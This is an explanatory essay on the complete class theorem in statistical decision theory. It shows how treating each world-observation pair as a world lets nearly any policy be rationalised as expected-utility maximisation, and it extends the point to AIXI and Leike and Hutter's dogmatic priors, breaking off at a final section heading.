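# Why a rich enough space of possible worlds lets any decision procedure be rationalised as expected-utility maximisation

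## What does it mean to say that a decision procedure maximises expected utility?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty in economics, statistics and much of philosophy. An agent that follows it gives a probability to each way the world might be and a number, called a utility, to each outcome. It then picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Hardly anybody decides by doing this calculation, so defenders of the theory tend to make the weaker claim that a sensible agent chooses *as if* it had done the calculation, for some probabilities and utilities.

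A well-known argument for the weaker claim is the complete class theorem, a result in mathematical statistics from the 1940s. Roughly, a decision procedure either matches expected-utility maximisation under some probabilities or has an alternative that does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. The theorem excludes many procedures when worlds are described coarsely, but almost none when the description of a world also specifies what the agent will observe.

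### An umbrella and a forecast

Suppose an agent is about to leave home and there are two possible worlds, Rain and Dry. A *possible world* is a full description of everything relevant to the decision that the agent does not control. Before acting, the agent receives an *observation*, which here is a forecast of either "rain" or "dry". The forecast is right 80% of the time in either world. The probability of an observation in a given world is its *likelihood*, so a forecast of "rain" has likelihood 0.8 in Rain and 0.2 in Dry. The agent then takes an umbrella or leaves it. The *loss* of an action is how bad it is in a given world. Loss is utility with the sign reversed, so minimising expected loss is the same as maximising expected utility. Here the loss is 1 for the wrong choice (getting wet or carrying an unneeded umbrella) and 0 for the right one.

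A *policy*, or decision procedure, is a rule that assigns an action to every observation. With two forecasts and two actions, there are four policies. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proposed judging a policy entirely by its *risk*, which is its average loss in one world over the observations that world may produce. An agent that follows the forecast is wrong in Rain only when the forecast reads "dry", which happens 20% of the time, so its risk is 0.2 in Rain and, by the same reasoning, 0.2 in Dry. An agent that always takes the umbrella is never wrong in Rain and always wrong in Dry.

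| Policy | Risk in Rain | Risk in Dry | Expected loss if Rain has probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always take the umbrella | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |
| Always leave it | 1 | 0 | p |
| Do the reverse of the forecast | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The risks alone do not determine which policy is best, because always taking the umbrella has the lowest risk in Rain and always leaving it has the lowest risk in Dry. The last column adds a *prior*, the probabilities given to the worlds before the agent has observed anything. A policy with the lowest expected loss under a given prior is *Bayes-optimal* for that prior. If p is the prior probability of rain, following the forecast beats always taking the umbrella when 0.2 is less than 1 − p, and beats always leaving it when 0.2 is less than p. Following the forecast is therefore best when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, with ties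 at the two ends. Above 0.8 the agent should always take the umbrella, and below 0.2 it should always leave it.

The agent reaches the same answer if it waits for the forecast, updates its probabilities by Bayes' theorem and then picks the better action. Starting from p = 0.5, a reading of "rain" raises the probability of rain to 0.8, and the agent takes the umbrella. Starting from p = 0.9, a reading of "dry" lowers it only to about 0.69, so the agent still takes the umbrella. Wald expressed such rules as a threshold on the ratio of likelihoods. Here, the reading "rain" is four times as likely in Rain as in Dry, and the reading "dry" is a quarter as likely. The agent takes the umbrella whenever this ratio exceeds (1 − p)/p. A threshold between 1/4 and 4 yields the policy of following the forecast, a lower one yields always taking the umbrella, and a higher one yields always leaving it at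 home. No threshold yields the reverse policy, because the agent would have to take the umbrella at the lower ratio, when the reading is "dry", and leave it at home at the higher one, when the reading is "rain".

The table shows the same failure, since reversing the forecast has an expected loss of 0.8 under every prior and following it has an expected loss of 0.2. Following *dominates* reversing, meaning it is no worse in any world and better in at least one. Here it is better in both worlds, so it *strictly dominates*. A policy is *admissible* when no alternative dominates it.

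The alternatives have to include random mixtures. In *Complete Class*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Demski (2018) gives a case with two worlds and no observations. Action A is worth 2 in both worlds, B is worth 1 in the first and 10 in the second, and C is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither B nor C dominates A, since each does worse than A in one world. But an agent who tosses a fair coin to choose between B and C averages 5.5 in both worlds, which beats A. Whatever the probabilities of the two worlds, at least one of B and C has an expected value of 5.5 or more, so no prior makes A best.

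### The complete class theorem

A set of policies is a *complete class* if, for every policy outside the set, some policy inside it dominates the outsider. An agent who cares only about risk can then confine its search to the set. Wald's book credits the concept, and the first result about it, to the statistician Erich Lehmann. The general result followed soon after, when Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that under weak conditions every procedure has a Bayes-optimal counterpart whose risk is no higher in any world. For finite problems there is a sharper statement:

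If there are finitely many worlds, observations and actions, and the agent may randomise, then a policy is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal under some prior with *full support*, meaning a prior that gives every possible world a probability above zero.

The "if" half has a short proof. Suppose a policy is Bayes-optimal under a full-support prior, but some rival dominates it. The rival's risk is then no higher in any world and lower in at least one. That world has positive probability, so the rival's expected loss is also lower, which contradicts the first policy's optimality. Rougier set this half as an exercise in *HW4, Theory of Inference 2016/7*, without the restriction to finitely many worlds.

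The prior comes from the "only if" half, which is easiest to understand with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the risk in Rain and the vertical axis shows the risk in Dry, so better policies lie further down and to the left. Each of the four umbrella policies is a point. Always taking the umbrella is at (0, 1), always leaving it is at (1, 0), following the forecast is near the origin, and reversing the forecast is at (0.8, 0.8). By randomising between policies, the agent can reach every point in the four-sided figure with these corners, and no point outside it.

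Now pick an admissible policy, say following the forecast. Anything that dominated it would lie in the quadrant below and to the left of (0.2, 0.2). Since the policy is admissible, the figure of achievable risks and this quadrant of improvements have no point in common. Both are convex, which means that each contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. According to the separating-hyperplane theorem, a straight line can always be drawn between two convex sets that do not overlap (with three worlds it is a plane, and with more worlds a hyperplane). This line cannot slope upwards, because the quadrant runs on for ever both downwards and leftwards, and an upward-sloping line would cut through it. So the line has an equation of the form

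a × (risk in Rain) + b × (risk in Dry) = c,

where neither a nor b is negative and at least one of them is positive. Divide through by a + b and the two weights add up to 1. They are now a prior. The line passes through the chosen policy, and every achievable point lies on it or on its far side, so no policy has a lower weighted average of risks. That is what Bayes-optimal means.

The slope of the line gives the prior. At (0.2, 0.2) the figure has a corner, and many lines touch it there without entering. The steepest runs along the edge towards (0, 1) and corresponds to a probability of rain of 0.8. The shallowest runs along the edge towards (1, 0) and corresponds to 0.2. These are the ends of the interval that the table gave. At a point partway along an edge, only one line touches the figure without entering, so only one prior works. For example, an agent who tosses a coin each morning to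 choose between following the forecast and taking the umbrella regardless has risks (0.1, 0.6), which are optimal only if the prior probability of rain is exactly 0.8. For the reverse policy the construction cannot start, because the quadrant below (0.8, 0.8) contains achievable points.

### Priors that give a world no chance

If the separating line is exactly horizontal or vertical, one of the weights is zero. Under a prior that gives Dry zero probability, losses in Dry don't affect the expected loss. Suppose the agent could also carry two umbrellas, at a loss of 0 in Rain and 2 in Dry. Carrying one umbrella dominates carrying two, but under a prior that gives Rain probability 1 the two actions tie, so carrying two counts as Bayes-optimal. For the theorem to guarantee both that good policies are Bayes-optimal and that Bayes-optimal policies are good, the prior must have full support, meaning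 that it gives every world a positive probability.

Demski at first assumed that the separation argument guarantees full support. A commenter on the essay, jessicata, found a counterexample. An agent must announce a probability q that a coin will land heads, and its loss is the squared error, which is (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails. Consider the policy of always announcing 0. It has no loss on tails, where any other announcement has some, so nothing dominates it. But an agent whose probability of heads is p minimises its expected loss by announcing p, so announcing 0 is optimal only under the prior that rules heads out. Demski conceded that the separating line guarantees only "no worse", where he had assumed "better", and added that he could not see how to build such a case with finitely many actions.

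There is no such case, and a coarser version of the coin game shows why. Suppose the agent can announce only multiples of 0.1. The nearest rival to 0 is then 0.1, which has the lower expected loss only when p exceeds 0.05. Any prior probability of heads up to 0.05 therefore makes "always announce 0" optimal, and nearly all of those priors have full support. With steps of 0.01, the limit falls to 0.005. The range of positive probabilities that work shrinks with the step and disappears only when the announcements form a continuum. In the picture, the continuous game has a curved boundary that becomes exactly horizontal at its end point. Finitely many policies instead make a figure with corners and straight edges, where a horizontal line can be tilted a little.

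The general proof for finite problems uses linear programming. An admissible policy with risks r₁, …, rₙ in the n worlds has the lowest total risk among policies whose risk in each world i is at most rᵢ, because only policies with identical risks meet all these caps. Minimising total risk under the caps is a linear programme, so the duality theorem supplies a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each cap. With these multipliers, the policy also minimises the sum of (1 + λᵢ) × (risk in world i) over all policies, without the caps. Every weight 1 + λᵢ is at least 1, so dividing the weights by their total gives a prior with full support. In the continuous coin game, no finite multiplier is large enough to keep the original policy optimal once the caps are removed.

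For curved figures, a slightly weaker result holds. Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved in *Admissible Points of Convex Sets* (1953) that points that are optimal under strictly positive weights come arbitrarily close to every admissible point. Peleg gave a new proof in *Topological properties of the efficient point set* (1972). In the coin game, for example, each announcement p between 0 and 1 is optimal under its own full-support prior, and these announcements come arbitrarily close to 0.

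"Finite" has to cover worlds, observations and actions together to guarantee a full-support prior. Shaw (2019), in *Statistical Inference*, states Wald's theorem for finitely many worlds and observations. The continuous coin game meets that condition, but the condition does not guarantee full support. Having finitely many worlds and actions is not enough either. Suppose an instrument replaces the forecast and can give arbitrarily strong evidence for Dry without ruling out Rain. Always taking the umbrella is still admissible, because leaving it behind on any set of readings would raise the risk in Rain above zero. But under any full-support prior, some reading would be strong enough to make the agent leave the umbrella behind, so "always take" is optimal only under a prior that gives Rain probability 1.

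### Infinitely many worlds or actions

Most problems in statistics are infinite, and Wald's theory covers them by using looser notions of optimality. He called a policy a Bayes solution "in the wide sense" if, along some sequence of priors, the gap between its expected loss and the lowest achievable approaches zero. He showed that these policies form a complete class under very general conditions. The policies that are optimal under a single prior form a complete class only under further restrictions on the problem.

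Without some restriction, things can go wrong earlier, because the admissible policies need not form a complete class. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*, describe a forecaster who announces probabilities for an event and for its complement. The forecaster pays squared error on both, plus a penalty of 0.5 for each announcement on the wrong side of one half. By randomising between announcements just below and just above one half, the forecaster can bring its two risks close to the line segment from (0.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 0.5), but no ordinary policy reaches the segment except at its midpoint, (1, 1). Many policies just above the segment are inadmissible, yet no admissible policy dominates them. Each is dominated by another policy, which is itself dominated by another, and so on without end.

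Schervish and colleagues close the gap by allowing probabilities that are only finitely additive, meaning that the probabilities of separate events must add up when there are finitely many events but need not when there are infinitely many. A randomisation of this kind can put probability 1 on every interval that ends just below one half. With such randomisations and priors, and assuming only that losses are bounded below, every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal and the admissible policies form a complete class. This result is very general mathematically, but it is strained as a description of an agent, since it is hard to see how anyone would carry out a randomisation that always lands just below one half while giving no particular number a positive chance. Demski keeps to the finite case and regards the justification for Bayesian reasoning as weaker outside it.

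### What people wanted from the theorem

Wald discussed Bayes solutions mainly because they appeared in his theorems, not to defend priors. He wrote that in many statistical problems one cannot postulate that a prior exists, and that where one does exist, the experimenter usually does not know it. He modelled the problem as a game against Nature, in which a reasonable experimenter might choose the policy whose *worst* risk is smallest. In the umbrella problem, that policy is to follow the forecast, and its worst risk is 0.2. An agent who reasons this way does not assign a probability to rain, but its behaviour is Bayes-optimal under every prior from 0.2 to 0.8.

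Others saw the result as a foundation for probability. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, argued from the analysis of admissibility that "personalistic" statistics, which treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief, was a natural late development of the ideas of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. He granted that this was controversial. Neyman and Pearson judged statistical methods by their error rates and saw no role for degrees of belief.

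The premise seems modest. The agent only has to refuse a policy when another is at least as good in every world and better in some, and a prior with an instruction to minimise expected loss follows from the geometry. Demski prefers this to the more familiar arguments from exploitation. In a Dutch book, a bettor accepts a set of bets that together guarantee a loss; in a money pump, an agent with circular preferences pays to trade its way back to where it started. He objects to faulting an agent's actual decisions for what would happen in these hypothetical games. A complete class argument concerns only the decision at hand and identifies a policy the agent already has reason to prefer.

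But the prior from the proof need not have influenced the decision. jessicata made this point with Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing gains between two parties by maximising the product of their individual gains. The outcome always maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, but the weights are known only after the rule has chosen. She called this a rationalisation of the outcome, not the procedure that generated it, and suggested that the same criticism applies to Bayesianism. Demski basically agreed. The umbrella case supports her point, since an agent who follows forecasts from habit, one who guards against the worst case and one who has calculated that rain has a probability of 0.4 all behave alike. To *rationalise* a policy, then, is to find a prior and a utility function under which it is optimal, whether or not they produced it, and the complete class theorem provides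 only this kind of rationalisation.

The premises are also stronger than they look. The losses must be numbers that can be averaged, which Demski at first justifies with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives utilities from preferences among gambles. The likelihoods must also be given. In the umbrella problem, for example, reversing the forecast is a mistake only because the forecast is right 80% of the time in both Rain and Dry. Demski finds it strange to assume likelihoods in an argument meant to show why agents should use probabilities at all, and he would rather count a forecast's error as part of the world.

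## How can pairing worlds with observations make every policy optimal?

Counting a forecast's error as part of the world splits each world in two. Rain becomes a world where it rains after a forecast of "rain" and a world where it rains after a forecast of "dry", and Dry splits the same way. Each of the four is a *world-observation pair*, a possible world that also fixes which observation the agent receives. The complete class theorem still holds for pairs, but it excludes far fewer policies.

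A commenter on LessWrong pointed this out in 2012 in *Stupid Questions Open Thread Round 4*, a thread for basic questions. Someone there had asked whether a Bayesian can always turn a decision under ignorance, where the agent has no probabilities for some outcomes, into an ordinary decision under risk by picking a prior. The first reply offered the complete class theorem as a reason for doing so. When a reader asked how the theorem supports this, the explanation came with a warning. The theorem assumes that each world produces the data by a random process. This looks harmless, because one can absorb the observation into the choice of world. But if every pair counts as a world, the space of priors is so large that it "can be used to justify any decision". (The comment adds a version for an agent that acts over time, with a prior on which the universe may end after any step.)

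### Reversing the forecast

A pair contains only one forecast, so there is nothing to average over, and a policy's risk in a pair is the loss of the action it picks there. The table shows these losses and the expected loss under one particular prior.

| Policy | Rain, "rain" | Rain, "dry" | Dry, "rain" | Dry, "dry" | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prior probability* | *0.1* | *0.4* | *0.4* | *0.1* | |
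| Follow the forecast | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always take the umbrella | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always leave it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Do the reverse of the forecast | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Reversing the forecast is now the best policy, although no prior could justify it when there were two worlds. Its risk then gave a weight of 20% to the days with a wrong forecast, when it succeeds, and 80% to the other days, when it fails. With four worlds, a policy that dominates it must do at least as well on the wrong-forecast days alone, and reversing is always right on those days.

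Random mixtures of the policies don't dominate any of them either. The losses in each row add up to 2, so the losses of any mixture also add up to 2, and a dominating policy would need a smaller total. A prior of 1/4 on each pair therefore gives all four policies an expected loss of 0.5, which makes them all optimal. Shifting weight towards the pairs with a wrong forecast breaks the tie in favour of reversing.

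Banning zero probabilities doesn't rule out this prior either, since every pair in the table has a positive probability. The agent reasons correctly from its prior. It thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and that the forecast is wrong 80% of the time. When the forecast is "rain", it applies Bayes' theorem, concludes that the weather will be dry with probability 0.8, and leaves the umbrella at home.

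### The exact result

The same construction works for other decisions. For each observation, we choose a world where the policy's action is better than all the others, and put most of the observation's weight on the pair that joins it to this world. If the action's loss is at least g lower than every other action's in the chosen world, and at most D higher than any other action's in the remaining worlds, the action is optimal as long as the chosen world has at least D/(g + D) of the observation's weight. In the umbrella example, g and D are both 1, so half the weight is enough, and the prior in the table uses 80%.

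Some reasonable actions are not best in any world. Suppose the agent can also wear a hooded raincoat, at a loss of 0.3 in both Rain and Dry. Someone who knew the weather would never choose it, but when Rain and Dry are equally likely, it beats taking or leaving the umbrella, which each have an expected loss of 0.5. For a policy that picks the raincoat after some observation, the prior should split that observation's weight evenly between the two worlds. The 2012 comment mentions only priors that put all of each observation's weight on a single pair, which would not cover this case.

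"Any decision" is also slightly too strong. The exact result is as follows.

Suppose there are finitely many worlds, observations and actions, and every pair of a world and an observation counts as possible. Then a policy is admissible over these pairs if and only if each action it picks is admissible in the same problem without observations.

For one direction, suppose that after some observation the policy picks an action that an alternative dominates. A new policy that picks the alternative after that observation, and is otherwise the same, dominates the original. Its loss is the same in pairs with a different observation, and in pairs with this observation its loss is never higher and is lower in at least one.

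For the other direction, suppose a rival policy dominates the original. The rival must then do better in at least one pair. After the observation in that pair, the rival's action is no worse in any world paired with that observation and better in at least one, so it dominates the original policy's action. If the rival is a random mixture of policies, the same argument applies to the mixture of actions it produces after that observation.

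We build the prior by applying the finite theorem once for each observation. Every admissible action is optimal under some full-support prior over the original worlds. For each observation, we take a prior that makes the policy's action optimal and multiply it by a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Together, the products form a full-support prior over the pairs. The policy's expected loss is then a sum with one term for each observation, and the policy minimises every term separately, whatever the weights. In the umbrella case, the agent could expect a forecast of "rain" on 99 days in 100 and still find it optimal to reverse every forecast, provided it thinks each kind of forecast more likely wrong than right.

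The theorem still excludes wasteful actions. Suppose one of the actions is to take the umbrella and also burn ten pounds. Taking the umbrella without burning the money is better in every world, so burning it is strictly dominated, and no beliefs about forecasts can make it optimal after an observation that the agent considers possible. But if the prior gives zero probability to every pair with a forecast of "dry", burning money after that forecast doesn't lower expected utility, and a policy that includes it can still be Bayes-optimal. Banning zero probabilities does rule out such policies.

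Game theorists know the underlying fact about single actions as Pearce's lemma, in which an opponent's strategies take the place of worlds. In a finite game, a strategy is a best reply to some belief about the opponent's play exactly when no other strategy, pure or mixed, strictly dominates it. The result for pairs applies the lemma once per observation. A policy is optimal under some prior that gives every observation a positive probability if and only if none of its actions is strictly dominated. Requiring the prior to have full support also excludes weakly dominated actions, such as carrying two umbrellas where one would do.

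Neither version connects what the agent does after one observation with what it does after another. For example, suppose the forecast is a dial with ten readings, all possible in both worlds and each with a different likelihood ratio. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign "take" or "leave" to the readings. With known likelihoods, only 11 of them are admissible, one for each place where Wald's threshold can fall among the readings, but all 1,024 are admissible when worlds are paired with observations.

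The agent can even respond to something that has no bearing on the weather. Suppose it takes the umbrella on odd dates and leaves it on even ones. If odd and even dates are equally likely in both worlds, this policy has a risk of 0.5 in each, and always wearing the raincoat dominates it with a risk of 0.3. Over pairs of weather and date, however, the policy is admissible, since it is optimal under some prior that connects odd dates with rain. If the agent instead tosses a private coin on each date to decide whether to take the umbrella, this mixed action has an expected loss of 0.5 in every pair, so the raincoat still dominates it.

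### Where the likelihoods went

The reason for all this is that the probability of a pair is a product:

probability of (world, observation) = probability of the world × likelihood of the observation in that world.

Any prior over pairs splits into the probability of each world and the likelihood of each observation given that world, so an agent that may choose any prior over pairs may also choose any likelihoods. In the original theorem, the likelihoods were fixed and only the probabilities of the worlds could be chosen.

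With m worlds, a prior has m − 1 free numbers, because the probabilities must add up to 1. With n observations there are mn pairs, and a prior over them has mn − 1 free numbers. The difference, m(n − 1), is the number of free likelihoods, n − 1 for each world. Pairing worlds with observations raises the number of free numbers from one to three in the umbrella problem, and from 9 to 999 in a problem with 10 worlds and 100 observations.

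Three numbers specify a prior in the umbrella example, so the possible priors form a tetrahedron with one corner for each pair of world and forecast. By symmetry, each of the four policies is optimal in a quarter of its volume. If the forecast is known to be right 80% of the time in both worlds, the remaining priors lie on a straight segment through the tetrahedron, with one point for each probability of rain. The segment passes through the regions where it is optimal to always leave the umbrella, to follow the forecast, or to always take the umbrella, but not the region where it is optimal to do the opposite of the forecast.

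In *Complete Class*, Demski observes that the proof never uses the agent's uncertainty about which world is actual. It needs only a ranking of the actions for each world, so the worlds could also be read as people, and dominance as a change that helps somebody and harms nobody. The original problem then has one person for Rain and one for Dry. The person for Rain cares about the average over forecasts and will accept a bad result after a wrong forecast in return for good results after right ones. Pairing replaces this person with two people, who each care about a single forecast. Switching from reversing the forecast to following it now harms one of them, so following no longer dominates reversing. Finer worlds mean more people who could be harmed, so fewer changes count as improvements and more policies are undominated.

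### Demski's dilemma

Demski pairs worlds with observations to avoid assuming a probability of error. In *Complete Class*, he allows only likelihoods of zero and one. The standard theorem already covers this case, so the proof doesn't change. His example is a thermometer that reads one degree when the true temperature is zero. Instead of giving this error a probability, he counts each combination of temperature and reading as a separate world, such as one where the temperature is zero and the reading is one, and another where both are zero. He says this doesn't limit what the framework can express.

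Multiplying any prior over the old worlds by the likelihoods of the observations gives a prior over pairs, under which every policy has the same expected loss as before. But the pairs also allow many other priors, so the theorem rules out far fewer policies. Suppose somebody brings the plants indoors when the thermometer reads 20 degrees and leaves them out when it reads −5. If the thermometer is known to be fairly accurate, another policy does better whatever the temperature. But if each world includes the thermometer's error, there is a world where the reading is 20 and the temperature is −5, and another where the reading is −5 and the temperature is 20. A prior that puts high enough probability on these worlds makes the policy optimal.

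A policy is admissible over all pairs if and only if it is admissible, in the ordinary sense, under *some* set of positive likelihoods. If it is admissible over pairs, it is optimal under a full-support prior, which factors into a prior over worlds and the required likelihoods. Conversely, a rival that dominates a policy pair by pair also dominates it on average under every set of positive likelihoods. After Demski's step, a policy therefore only has to make sense with some possible thermometer, even one that is usually wrong, rather than with the thermometer the agent has.

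A compromise is to leave some pairs out. Suppose the agent knows that the thermometer is never off by more than two degrees. This is a claim about what can happen and uses no probabilities, so Demski could accept it. The exact result then still applies, except that the action after each reading must be admissible in the worlds compatible with that reading. Bringing the plants indoors at a reading of 20 is now a mistake, because no world has both that reading and a frost. But readings of 1 and −1 are each compatible with temperatures on both sides of freezing, so an agent may still bring the plants in at 1 and leave them out at −1. The agent has to respect what a reading rules out, but it can treat what a reading only makes more or less likely however it likes, and most of what people learn from instruments is of this second kind.

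Demski remarks that the theorem supports only "some" prior, not a particular one, and that realistic agents have further reasons to favour priors that are as spread out as possible. This advice helps little when the prior is over pairs. The most spread-out prior gives each of the four umbrella pairs a probability of 1/4. Under it, the forecast carries no information and all four policies tie. Limiting the likelihoods would help more, but it would bring back the assumption he set out to remove.

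Demski's treatment of random mixtures runs into a similar problem. The proof needs mixtures, which come with probabilities, so he sketches a way to put the coin-flips inside the world as well, by splitting each world into sub-worlds where the coins land differently. In his earlier example, tossing a coin between B and C beat action A, which is worth 2 in both worlds. But B is worth only 1 in the first world, so in the sub-world of the first world where the coin selects B, the agent would have done better with A. If an improvement must be no worse in *every* sub-world, the toss no longer dominates A, and A becomes admissible even though no prior makes it best.

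The argument works again only if the agent trades one sub-world off against another, for instance by treating heads and tails as interchangeable. This assumes much less than a full set of probabilities, but it is already a judgement, or nearly one, about how likely the coin is to land each way. Demski cites a theorem by Marcus Pivato that gives numerical utilities for suitable preferences. He describes his own treatment as brief and says a detailed version is still to be written.

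### Is the theorem at fault?

The theorem holds for both two worlds and four. Pairing also makes no difference to an agent that already has beliefs about the forecast. If the agent gives rain a probability of 0.5 and thinks the forecast is right 80% of the time, its prior over the four pairs, in the order of the table, is 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Following the forecast then has an expected loss of 0.2, as before, and is still the best policy.

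Decision rules that use no prior are more sensitive than Bayesian ones to how finely the worlds are described. Wald's cautious experimenter, who picks the policy with the smallest worst-case risk, followed the forecast when there were two worlds. When each world is paired with an observation, following the forecast has a worst-case risk of 1, and so does every other policy that never randomises. The lowest worst-case risk is 0.5, and only ignoring the forecast and tossing a fair coin achieves it. Dominance and worst-case reasoning both compare policies world by world, so both depend on what counts as a world.

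This is a problem for anyone who wants to derive beliefs from the theorem. In the original question in *Stupid Questions Open Thread Round 4*, for example, an agent that doesn't know how far to trust a forecast might hope the theorem will settle the matter by giving it a reason to choose a prior. But over pairs of worlds and observations, anything it was already inclined to do fits some prior, as long as it avoids dominated actions, so advising it to choose a prior would not change its behaviour. The commenter concluded much the same, adding that people who argue for expected-utility maximisation normally want a stronger claim than that every procedure corresponds to some prior.

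The discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes several stronger claims. One is that any system either acts like an expected-utility maximiser under some probabilistic model or wastes resources. The essay itself denies that the usual theorems, including the complete class theorem, establish this. Pairing raises a separate objection, which applies even where the claim is true. It is true for a single finite decision with the losses given, where any policy that no prior makes optimal is dominated by some alternative. But when the prior is over pairs of worlds and observations, an agent that does the reverse of every forecast also "acts like an expected-utility maximiser". Knowing that a system fits this description therefore doesn't let us predict whether it will take an umbrella when the forecast is rain.

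A problem can exclude policies if the same world can produce several different observations with known probabilities. A policy's action after one observation then affects the same risk as its action after another, so a rival can dominate it by doing slightly worse after the rare observation and much better after the common one. When each world contains only one observation, a rival can't offset a loss after one observation with a gain after another in the same world. The number of worlds is therefore not quite the right test, although the 2012 comment concludes that the theorem isn't very interesting unless there are few of them. Four worlds were enough to make every umbrella policy admissible, while a problem with thousands of worlds can exclude nearly all policies if the likelihoods are fixed.

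## Does the result hold for an agent that learns and acts over time?

Suppose the agent faces the umbrella problem every morning. It starts out believing that forecasts are usually wrong, but sees them come true about four days in five. If its prior gives any weight to reliable forecasts, it will eventually start following them. Learning therefore seems to restore some of the constraint on behaviour that the theorem lost when we paired worlds with observations, because an odd prior can justify odd behaviour only until the agent has seen enough evidence.

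But the umbrella agent sees the weather whether or not it takes the umbrella. In many other problems, an agent finds out what an action does only by trying it, so an agent that expects an action to be disastrous won't try it and won't learn whether it was right. The clearest example of how much this matters is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

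### How AIXI works

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy assigns an action to every history. An *environment* is a rule that assigns a probability to each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action.

Here the possible worlds are environments. In the umbrella problem, we fixed the loss of each action in each world before looking for a prior. But an environment determines the rewards as well as the observations, so a prior over environments is also a prior over which actions are rewarded.

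AIXI's prior gives a positive weight to every computable environment, which roughly means every environment that a computer program could simulate. In the standard version, the weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program for the environment. The *universal mixture* is the weighted average of all these environments. AIXI chooses actions to maximise expected total reward under this mixture, discounting later rewards so that the total stays finite. The *value* of a policy is this expected total, rescaled so that getting the highest reward at every step gives a value of 1.

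The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the choice of *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Different machines give different weights, so there are many universal priors and many versions of AIXI. All of these priors have full support, since they don't rule out any computable environment.

### A universe that may end at any step

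The 2012 comment about pairing worlds with observations claims that in AIXI's setting, for any decision procedure, there is a prior that rationalises it. To rationalise a policy f, suppose the universe ends after step N with probability 2⁻ᴺ, and the agent then receives a bonus if its last action was the one f picks.

Step 1 is the last with probability 1/2, step 2 with probability 1/4, and step N with probability 2⁻ᴺ. The agent reaches step N with probability 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾, so once it gets there, the chance that the step is the last is 2⁻ᴺ / 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾ = 1/2. Matching f is therefore worth half the bonus at every step the agent reaches. Earlier actions don't affect the bonus, so matching f now doesn't reduce the bonus the agent can get later.

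The bonus has to outweigh any ordinary rewards. Suppose these are at most r per step. The agent expects the universe to last two more steps on average, counting the current one, so it can gain at most 2r in ordinary rewards by departing from f. It also loses at least half the bonus by departing, so any bonus above 4r makes f the best policy after every history.

In standard AIXI, the bonus would have to arrive with a final observation before the history ends. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises the model so that a history that ends can have its own utility. There may then be no optimal policy unless the utility function meets a continuity condition.

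Experience weakens this prior, though, because AIXI must also give some weight to environments that go on. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 999 to 1 that it lives in the universe that may end, rather than in one that lasts but otherwise looks the same. Each step it survives halves these odds. After ten steps they are about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1 the other way. The prior can justify f for a short time, but an agent that survives long enough stops believing in the bonus.

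### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a prior without this weakness. They take any computable policy and any universal mixture, and add an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, the environment gives a reward of 0 for ever, which they call hell. They call the prior *dogmatic* because the threat of hell keeps the agent following the policy as if it were an ideology.

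For any computable policy, universal mixture and number ε above zero, there is a universal prior under which the policy's action is the only optimal one after certain histories. These are all the histories in which the agent has followed the policy so far and the mixture gives the policy a value above ε.

In the proof, the new prior puts a weight of 1/2 on the punishing environment and ε/2 on the original mixture. (In this theory the weights may add up to less than 1, and only their ratio matters here.) If ε is 0.1, the mixture's weight is 0.05, a tenth of the punishing environment's, so the punishing environment has a share of 10/11 and the mixture 1/11. Every computable environment in the mixture therefore keeps a positive share too.

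If the agent has followed the policy so far, the punishing environment and the mixture gave the same probability to everything that has happened, so their shares are still 10/11 and 1/11. The agent then compares following the policy with departing from it.

| Next action | Value in the punishing environment (share 10/11) | Value in the original mixture (share 1/11) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
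| Follow the policy | the policy's value | the policy's value | above 0.1 |
| Depart from it | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091 |

Departing is worth at most 0.091, even if it leads to the highest possible reward for ever in the original mixture. Following the policy is worth more than 0.1 by assumption, so the agent follows it. For other values of ε, departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is always below ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent follows the policy as long as it expects this to earn at least about 1% of the highest possible reward.

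The policy can be bad. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for every correctly predicted bit of a sequence and follows a policy that gets every third bit right. It earns 1/3 per step on average, while an agent that guesses at random earns 1/2. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI sticks to the worse policy. It can likewise always pull the same arm of a slot machine that has better arms, as long as that arm gives some reward.

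The condition on ε does exclude some behaviour, because an agent that expects almost no reward from following the policy has little to lose by departing from it. This helps explain an exception that Leike and Hutter mention. An AIXI that cares only about its next reward does succeed at predicting sequences. Once it has learned that the policy's next guess will be wrong, following the policy is worth close to 0 to it, so the threat of hell no longer deters it from departing.

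For computable policies, they also prove an approximate result without this condition. For any such policy and any positive tolerance, there is a universal prior under which the policy's value is within that tolerance of the best possible value. For example, always doing nothing is a computable policy, so it is almost optimal under some universal prior. The result closely resembles Wald's notion of a Bayes solution "in the wide sense".

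### Why experience doesn't correct it

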